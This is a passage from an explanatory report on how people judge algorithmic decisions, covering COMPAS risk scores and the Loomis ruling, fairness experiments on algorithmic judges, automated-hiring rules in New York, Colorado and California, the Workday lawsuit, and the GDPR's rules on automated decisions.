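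The most accurate system offered to the jurors was far better than a human expert but gave no explanation. On the Danish survey's figures, it scores -0.569, nearly the same as the -0.589 for the next most accurate system, which was equal to an expert and gave a partial explanation. The jurors were not offered the option the Danes liked best, a system as accurate and as explainable as a physician. To get a full explanation, they had to accept a system worse than a human expert, which the Danish survey never offered. On these figures, the jurors could have voted as they did without having very different values from the Danes.

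How researchers described performance could also have affected the results. The jurors saw an error rate for each system, while Danish respondents read only that a system was "somewhat" or "significantly" better than a physician. Ploug and colleagues avoided percentages because they can be hard to understand and can suggest false precision. That is a fair concern, but "significantly better" is easier to overlook than 100 extra misdiagnoses in every 1,000 patients.

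Neither the juries nor the slider experiments let people ask for a physician to take responsibility, which was the Danes' top priority. Adding that option can change which system looks best. A black box that outperforms doctors scores 1.331 with a physician responsible, while an explainable system that only equals doctors scores -1.113 if the system itself is responsible. The average Dane would therefore choose a more accurate black box with a responsible physician over an explainable system without one, even though explanation mattered far more than performance in the same survey.

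To test whether the two sets of results are compatible, researchers would need to ask the same people about accuracy, explanation and physician oversight together. They would have to state AI error rates both above and below a doctor's, offer partial as well as full explanations, and separate a physician's power to decide from legal responsibility. They would also have to tell respondents whether a physician's review reduces or increases errors, which none of these surveys did.

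## Risk scores and algorithmic judges in criminal justice

Respondents to the healthcare surveys wanted a physician to take responsibility for what an AI system recommends. American criminal courts already divide the work in a similar way. Programs estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but a judge passes the sentence. Whether the defendant may examine the program is a separate question, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

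### A score the defendant could not check

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

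The ratings describe groups, so a high rating means that people with a similar history have often reoffended. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has previously failed under supervision can therefore get a medium or high rating for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totalling six years in prison and five under supervision.

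Loomis argued that he could not dispute the scores without knowing how COMPAS calculated them. Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors, so the program was a black box for commercial rather than technical reasons. The two sides disagreed even about how it used sex. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared men only with other men.

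The court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, which covered facts such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could present other evidence that the scores were wrong. This let him correct a mistaken answer, but he could not argue that the program gave earlier arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much it gave them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

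### What the court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also could not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and they had to support the sentence with reasons independent of the scores.

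These rules are hard to apply, because refusing someone supervision in the community often means sending them to prison. They are also hard to enforce. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, a statement that neither Loomis nor an appeal court could test.

The court also required any report containing COMPAS scores to carry five warnings:

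- Northpointe has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed the program for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

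The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't indicate how much to discount a score, and they give the defendant nothing new to check. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### The dispute over unequal errors

The warning about minority offenders partly reflects an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which analysed the scores of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk by COMPAS, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

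Both claims can be true of the same program. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same percentages hold in each group: 70 percent of the people the program rates high-risk reoffend, and 30 percent of those it rates low-risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| People rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high-risk among those who do not reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
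| Rated low-risk among those who reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 400 (56%) |

A high rating indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, but people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one. This happens because more people in group A reoffend. In real data, part of the difference in recorded reoffending may come from heavier policing of one group.

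Explaining the formula would not remove the imbalance, which a simple formula can produce as easily as a complicated one. ProPublica detected the imbalance without seeing the formula. Choosing which kind of equality to give up is a value judgement, and Northpointe's secrecy made it harder for courts to see how the company had reached that judgement.

### Models short enough to read

The secrecy is harder to defend because COMPAS does not appear to be unusually accurate. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, and so did a formula using only age and previous convictions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, add that COMPAS's predictions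 were no fairer than the laypeople's.

In 2019, Rudin argued for interpretable models and gave an example short enough to memorise. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

The models' similar performance removes much of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation for this kind of risk score. When the 2019 juries voted on criminal justice, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy to get at least a partial explanation, but a police force using such a score might not have to give up any. The models may perform alike because reoffending is hard to predict from the facts they use, however a program combines them. A New York study put the accuracy of COMPAS at 71 percent. A system with much better data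 might outperform the short models, and the trade-off could then return.

### How fair people find an algorithmic judge

Even if people can understand a risk score, they may not accept a program as the judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who was refused a refund for a damaged camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case.

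| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | -0.466 | -0.578 |
| There is a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The preference for a human was clear but modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second, judging by the reported standard errors. It was not significantly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. Other studies, including Wang (2018) and Yalcin and colleagues (2022), also found a preference for humans. In the 2022 experiments, trust in algorithmic judges was especially low for emotionally complex cases, so the type of case may matter more than the John Smith stories suggest.

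In Chen and colleagues' bail experiment, a hearing and readable reasoning together raised the algorithm's fairness rating by 0.582 points, almost exactly the gap between the algorithm and a human judge. Participants considered an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither. This comparison favors the algorithm, because defendants can usually speak to a human judge and expect some reasons. A hearing and readable reasoning raised the human judge's ratings at least as much, so the gap remained when both judges offered them. A court that replaced its judges with algorithms but kept its procedures would probably seem less fair.

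Reasons may do more to close the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions if they concern the individual. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Some participants read only the outcome or a general rule, while others read how the rule applied to that person or what would have changed the decision. The individual reasons made decisions seem fairer than the general rule did. This effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases it effectively closed the gap. However, these were administrative decisions that carried no risk of prison.

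In the bail experiment, beliefs about whether Smith felt able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2 percent of the gap. Beliefs about how well the judge understood his perspective accounted for 12 percent, thoroughness for 27 percent and accuracy for 29 percent, even though participants had read that both judges were highly accurate. These estimates rest on strong assumptions. For example, someone may call an algorithmic judge inaccurate because they dislike it. Participants were also judging a stranger's hearing from a short description, which may not capture what it is like to plead with a computer. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard, and people may care more about that feeling in their own hearing.

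Most courts are more likely to give judges software than to replace them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement with 7,651 participants in sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, the fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared, even if the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals.

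The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm seem legitimate. Their finding also weakens any defence of the Wisconsin rules that relies on public acceptance, because if people are satisfied with a judge who only glances at a score before signing, their approval is not evidence that the judge would catch a mistake.

### Which errors people mind most

Beliefs about accuracy explain much of the preference for human judges, so it matters which mistakes people have in mind. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a conjoint survey of about 9,000 Americans, 4,784 of whom considered pretrial release. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, with different error rates. The table shows the effect of making each rate one percentage point worse.

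| One percentage point more of | Change in the chance that respondents choose the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Crime by defendants released by mistake | -1.1 points |
| Minority defendants jailed by mistake | -0.8 points |
| White defendants jailed by mistake | -0.6 points |
| Difference between the minority and white rates | -0.2 points |

Respondents cared most about crime and least about the difference between groups. On average, they valued eliminating a 20-point difference about as much as lowering both groups' rates of mistaken jailing by three points. They were told in the survey's introduction that unequal rates raised concerns about racial discrimination, but they had to calculate the difference themselves, which may have reduced its influence.

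Although respondents gave equality little weight, they minded mistakes against minority defendants more than mistakes against white defendants. If a judge wrongly jailed 30 percent of minority defendants and 10 percent of white defendants, changing both rates to 20 percent would, by these rounded estimates, make respondents six points more likely to choose that judge. Raising the white rate to 30 percent would also make the rates equal, but respondents would be eight points less likely to choose the judge. If the 20 percent policy also raised the crime rate by six points, respondents would be about evenly divided. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, similarly found that support for algorithms with more equal effects on different groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

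In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. The campaign may have led voters to give unfairness more weight than survey respondents did, but some voters may simply have preferred cash bail or disliked algorithms.

Respondents judged humans and algorithms by much the same standards. When performance was equal, they preferred humans on average, which Bansak and Paulson attribute to a large group who believed humans perform better in practice. A group of roughly the same size believed the opposite and tended to prefer algorithms. The survey did not include explanations, so it cannot show how many additional crimes or mistaken detentions people would accept in exchange for an explanation.

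### The wish to negotiate

Interviews can reveal wishes that survey designers did not anticipate. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers, from Google and the market research company Ipsos, adapted several scenarios from the British citizens' juries. Their law enforcement scenario was about face recognition rather than sentencing.

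Participants often wanted what the researchers call "negotiability", the ability to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria. The person asking accepts that the facts are correct and the rule was applied correctly, but wants an exception. One American gave the example of a family whose finances collapse after a child falls out of a tree and needs expensive treatment. Participants thought a human might make allowances for this but a program would not.

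Some participants saw consistency as a disadvantage because they had phoned a company twice, received two different answers and valued the second chance. One preferred a less accurate face recognition system because the police would trust it less and would not use its matches as evidence. These views conflict with the survey results in which people praised AI for treating everyone alike, though a person may want strict consistency for others and flexibility in their own case.

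The law already gives judges some flexibility in sentencing, since they consider a defendant's character and circumstances. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that judges need a conscience to recognise when a mechanically correct result is unacceptable and to use legal means to avoid it. But exceptions make sentencing less consistent, as overrides would in allocating livers, and they may favour defendants who are articulate or familiar to the judge. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions often adopt automation to remove such inconsistency.

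### Reasons, appeals and hearings

When people ask for an explanation, they may want reasons they can understand, grounds for an appeal, or a chance to be heard before the decision. The American study that found strong demand for explanations of parole decisions did not distinguish among these. Loomis's case shows that a defendant can get part of one without the others.

| What a defendant may want | What would provide it | What Loomis had |
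|---|---|---|
| Reasons to understand the score | The factors and their weights in plain language | Facts about his record, without their weights |
| Grounds to appeal | Enough detail to find a mistake, and someone with the power to correct it | A chance to correct his answers and argue that the scores were wrong |
| A chance to be heard | A judge who listens before deciding and is free to depart from the score | A sentencing hearing |

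Rudin's interpretable models provide reasons and many of the grounds for an appeal, because a defendant can recalculate the score and object to a particular rule. Post-hoc explanations, which may not match how the program works, are less useful for an appeal, and published error rates help only with challenges to the program as a whole. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, the legal scholars Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) base rights to explanation in court on the value of contesting decisions. For defendants who want to appeal, this basis is more suitable than a general promise of transparency.

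None of these proposals gives a defendant a hearing. Human oversight can provide one, but only if the overseer listens to the defendant as well as checking the program. Wisconsin's warnings are for the judge, so they do little to meet any of the defendant's three wishes.

The workshop participants disagreed about how closely explanations and appeals are connected. One American said that "you need the explanation to make the appeal". Another, discussing credit scores, was willing to choose the most accurate system without an explanation if they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone. A law requiring technical explanations would not have addressed that person's main concern.

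### Language models in court

*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* reports that courts are experimenting with language models to find legal sources, help draft documents, remove names from judgments and sort cases. These systems have no short list of factors that a defendant could check, so the solution that works for COMPAS can't be used for them.

Courts can endorse the same principles for judicial AI without offering the same protections. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compared courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China, and found basic differences in how they understand and apply words such as "transparency", "bias" and "fairness". A defendant therefore needs to know what a court must disclose, to whom, and whether anyone can challenge the result.

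A judge could use a language model to draft clear, individual reasons for a sentence, of the kind that made decisions seem fairer in the German experiment. But if the judge decided on other grounds, those reasons would mislead the defendant about what to appeal.

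## Automated hiring: what applicants want and what the rules require

Rejected job applicants often hear nothing and may never learn whether a person or a program turned them down, whereas a convicted defendant hears the judge's reasons and can appeal. Most of the 2019 jurors wanted to keep at least a partial explanation in recruitment, partly so that applicants could do better next time. New York City, which passed one of the first laws on automated hiring, instead requires employers to check whether their programs favour some groups over others.

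### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers programs that give candidates for jobs or promotions a score, a category or a recommendation. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the program must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score meets this condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors.

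An employer must have an independent auditor test a covered program for bias before using it and every year after that, and must publish a summary of the audit. Employers must also notify candidates ten business days in advance, as *Pramana* (2026) notes, and list the qualifications and characteristics the program will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one or tell candidates why the program rejected them.

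The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a program decides who gets an interview, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selected for interview | 300 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

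American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the program. The employer might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the program finds people who can do the job. A program that picked names at random would have ratios close to 1 and do well in an audit. A ratio of 0.75 could come from a biased program or from a real difference in relevant experience between groups, and the auditor doesn't have to find out which.

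When a hiring program scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

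Averages can hide differences too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes an audit of a public employment service that covered about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. Groups fared about equally overall, but the audit found disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group. Local Law 144 requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the program alone or the whole hiring process around it.

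### Few published audits and little enforcement

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, and employers published only 19 audits in the first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

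This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such programs, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues chose the phrase "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases from violations. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell either.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring programs did not reach the right place. The department had found one apparent violation among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The fines are modest for a large employer, starting at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and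 reaching up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

A system that depends on complaints works badly here because applicants rarely have anything specific to complain about. Someone who suspects that a program rejected her unfairly has no explanation to examine, and she can't calculate an impact ratio from her own case.

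### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including hiring, and given rejected applicants a right to the principal reasons for the decision. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies remain liable under existing discrimination laws.

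The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers programs whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so an employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview must still comply. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a program, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must send them a plain-language description of the decision and of the program's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the program's name and the kinds of personal data it used, correct factual errors in that data, and request a human review.

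The law defines human review more strictly than most laws do. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the law doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to know them. A company could therefore tell a rejected applicant that a program ranked her application and that the ranking counted against her, without saying what lowered it. She would have to ask for a review without knowing what to dispute, the same difficulty that liver patients had with their scores.

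Employers have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 20,000 applicants for 50 jobs will presumably argue that reviewing 19,950 rejections isn't commercially reasonable. Applicants can't sue under the law itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

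Much of the law's effect depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by the same date. The August 2026 draft set out what employers must tell rejected applicants and who may carry out the review, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The attorney general's office has said it will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

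California's new rules begin on the same day and, unusually, consider whether a program works. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only programs that make decisions without real human involvement. Companies that use one must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An employer is exempt if it uses the program solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the program does this accurately and without unlawful discrimination. In effect, California lets an employer substitute accuracy and fairness for human oversight. New York and Colorado don't require evidence that a hiring program predicts job performance, but the European Union's rules, which also cover hiring, do include accuracy.

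### The case against Workday

Applicants can also sue under older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software that Workday supplies to employers, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its screening programs discriminated by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because it is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

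The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes, which it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers configure the software and decide whom to reject, and that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted or screened them. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

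If Workday is right about the missing evidence, the applicants aren't to blame, because nobody had to tell most of them whether a program had scored them. A notice like Colorado's would help future applicants find out. Lin's case is largely about age, which New York's audits leave out, so those audits would not have settled its main question. The applicants' own expert did not analyse age either, because the data Workday had supplied did not include it.

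### What people say about automated hiring

For *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022. Only 7 percent favoured letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 71 percent opposed it. Fewer people, 41 percent, opposed using AI only to review applications, and 28 percent favoured it. Two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

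Of the same respondents, 47 percent thought AI would be better than humans at evaluating all applicants in the same way, and 15 percent thought it would be worse. Many of them evidently did not consider consistency reason enough to let a program decide. Similarly, most respondents to the liver survey expected AI to be consistent, but fewer found it acceptable.

Experiments suggest that at least part of the apparent preference for fair treatment over accuracy is a belief that algorithms will misjudge people. *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Lee, 2018) found that people considered humans and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating workers. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tested why, in four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and one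 in an organisation with 1,654. Participants thought that algorithms reduced people to numbers and ignored their circumstances, so they assumed that algorithmic decisions rested on less accurate information than identical decisions made by humans.

*User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, by Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), comes closest to ranking what the laws require. In 2021 they asked 225 people in Germany to pick the most and least important principles from sets of five. Each person considered one use of AI, and 46 considered recruitment. Since nobody could call everything important, the answers show more about priorities than ratings do.

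| Rank in recruitment | Principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system is secure against attack and unauthorised use |
| 2 | It does not harm people |
| 3 | Decisions are fair and free of discrimination |
| 4 | People control their personal data |
| 5 | A human controls whether the decision is carried out |
| 6 | The decision process is transparent and understandable |
| 7 | Audits identify and reduce errors |
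| 8 | Errors are traceable |
| 9 | The data and the decision process are correct and complete |
| 10 | Vendors and users of the system bear responsibility for mistakes |
| 11 | People know that AI is involved |

New York's law combines the seventh and eleventh principles to serve the third. Knowing that AI is involved ranked last in all four uses, and people who saw it in a set picked it as the least important 58 percent of the time. But the Workday case shows why a legislator might still require notice. Applicants who don't know that a program assessed them can't ask for a review or prove discrimination, so notice matters mainly because it helps them get things that people ranked higher.

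The ranking is weak evidence about how much respondents value accuracy, because no item mentioned choosing the best candidate. The closest item, which ranked ninth, concerned correct and complete data and processes. Avoiding harm to people ranked second, which is strange for a hiring program because the survey described harm in terms of physical danger. Some respondents were probably reacting to the principles in general rather than to hiring specifically. The exact order of the middle ranks means little because the survey had only 46 respondents, most of them young and recruited through social media and university networks.

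### A field experiment on AI job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment on how real applicants behave, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the company's AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

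The AI raised the share of applicants who received an offer from about 8.7 to 9.7 percent, an increase of 12 percent, although professional recruiters had predicted that it would do worse. Job starts rose by 18 percent, and the number of people still employed after 30 days rose by 17 percent. Both figures count everyone assigned to each type of interview, so they imply that new employees stayed at about the same rate whoever had interviewed them. There was no visible drop in the quality of hires, and Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 revision of the paper that the employees were no less productive.

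They attribute the improvement to consistency. The AI's interviews were more structured than the recruiters' and varied less between applicants, but the AI still responded to what each person said. Recruiters therefore had more relevant information and less noise from differences between interviewers. If that is right, consistency improved accuracy here while humans still made the decisions.

Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent chose the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly and were about equally likely to accept an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that some applicants refused to talk to the AI or had technical problems. The experiment covered one company, one country and one type of job, and the company owned the AI it was testing.

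### Why applicants may choose what survey respondents reject

The 78 percent figure does not necessarily conflict with the two-thirds of Americans who said they would avoid an employer that used AI, because the two groups faced different questions. Pew asked about AI that makes or helps make the decision. The applicants in the Philippines chose only who would interview them, knowing at most that the interviewer was a machine, and recruiters made the decision. Someone who opposes automated hiring decisions could choose the AI interview without contradiction.

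A survey respondent also gives up nothing by saying she would not apply, while an applicant who wants a job has reasons to choose whichever interview is quicker, easier to schedule or less intimidating. The applicant may also think the AI improves her chances. People who strongly object to automation may not have applied to a large recruitment company, so the experiment would have missed them. Lack of experience could be another reason for the difference, since Pew's respondents were imagining something most had never tried.

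Applicants' choices are only a partial guide to what the law should require, even though economists often trust choices more than opinions because choices have consequences. The experiment shows that most of these applicants did not mind an AI interviewer enough to avoid one. It can't show how much they would value an explanation or an appeal, because nobody offered them either. A person who needs work may also accept a process she considers unfair, just as many people accept contracts they would like the law to improve.

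### Accuracy when employers see only the people they hire

Accuracy is especially difficult to measure in hiring because an employer only sees how well someone works if it hires them. Suppose a program chooses 100 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 80 do well. The employer doesn't know how many of the other 900 would have done well.

| | 60% of those rejected would have done well | 10% of those rejected would have done well |
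|---|---|---|
| Hired and did well | 80 | 80 |
| Hired and did badly | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected but would have done well | 540 | 90 |
| Rejected and would have done badly | 360 | 810 |
| Right about | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |

The employer's records look the same in both cases. In the first, 62 percent of all applicants would have done well, so the program is only somewhat better than choosing at random. In the second, only 17 percent would have, and the program is very good. It is also debatable whether rejecting all 540 good applicants in the first case was a mistake, because the employer had only 100 jobs.

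An employer could find out more by hiring some low-scoring applicants at random, but few would accept the cost. Jabarian and Henkel's study avoids part of this problem by assigning applicants to interviewers at random, which made it possible to compare how many lasting employees each method produced without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done. The comparison shows which method works better for the employer, but not whether any particular applicant was rejected by mistake.

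Even for the people an employer hires, someone must decide what counts as doing well. Fernholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants "good" employees but predicts sales instead, because sales are easy to monitor. A program could predict sales accurately and still reject people who would have trained their colleagues or kept customers loyal. Whether someone stays for 30 days, one of the outcomes in the voice experiment, is even easier to measure but leaves out more of what makes a good employee.

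These difficulties matter for California's exemption, which depends on whether a program works. An employer could cite the 80 successful hires as evidence that it does, although a program barely better than chance could also have produced them. Rejected applicants would then lose their right to a human appeal because of records that don't include them.

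## The European Union's requirements and who wrote them

European Union law generally requires accuracy, human oversight and some explanation together, whereas California will let some employers show that a hiring program works instead of offering rejected applicants a human appeal. The EU requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems. Most other regulators had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU chose binding rules.

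### What people can demand under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

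Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions of this kind, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

None of these articles expressly requires an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions one, but recitals only help courts interpret the law. In 2017 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the GDPR let people learn how a system worked in general, but not why it had rejected them.

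The GDPR has weaker requirements for accuracy. Personal data must be accurate, and under Recital 71 organisations should minimise the risk of errors, but no article sets an accuracy standard for predictions. A credit agency could hold correct data about someone and still be bad at predicting whether they will repay a loan.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. Its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a loan application that a bank had rejected after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain much, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated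 the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, as Workday's critics say it does. An employer might still be subject to Article 22 even if a recruiter simply approves the result based on the score. But the ruling doesn't specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

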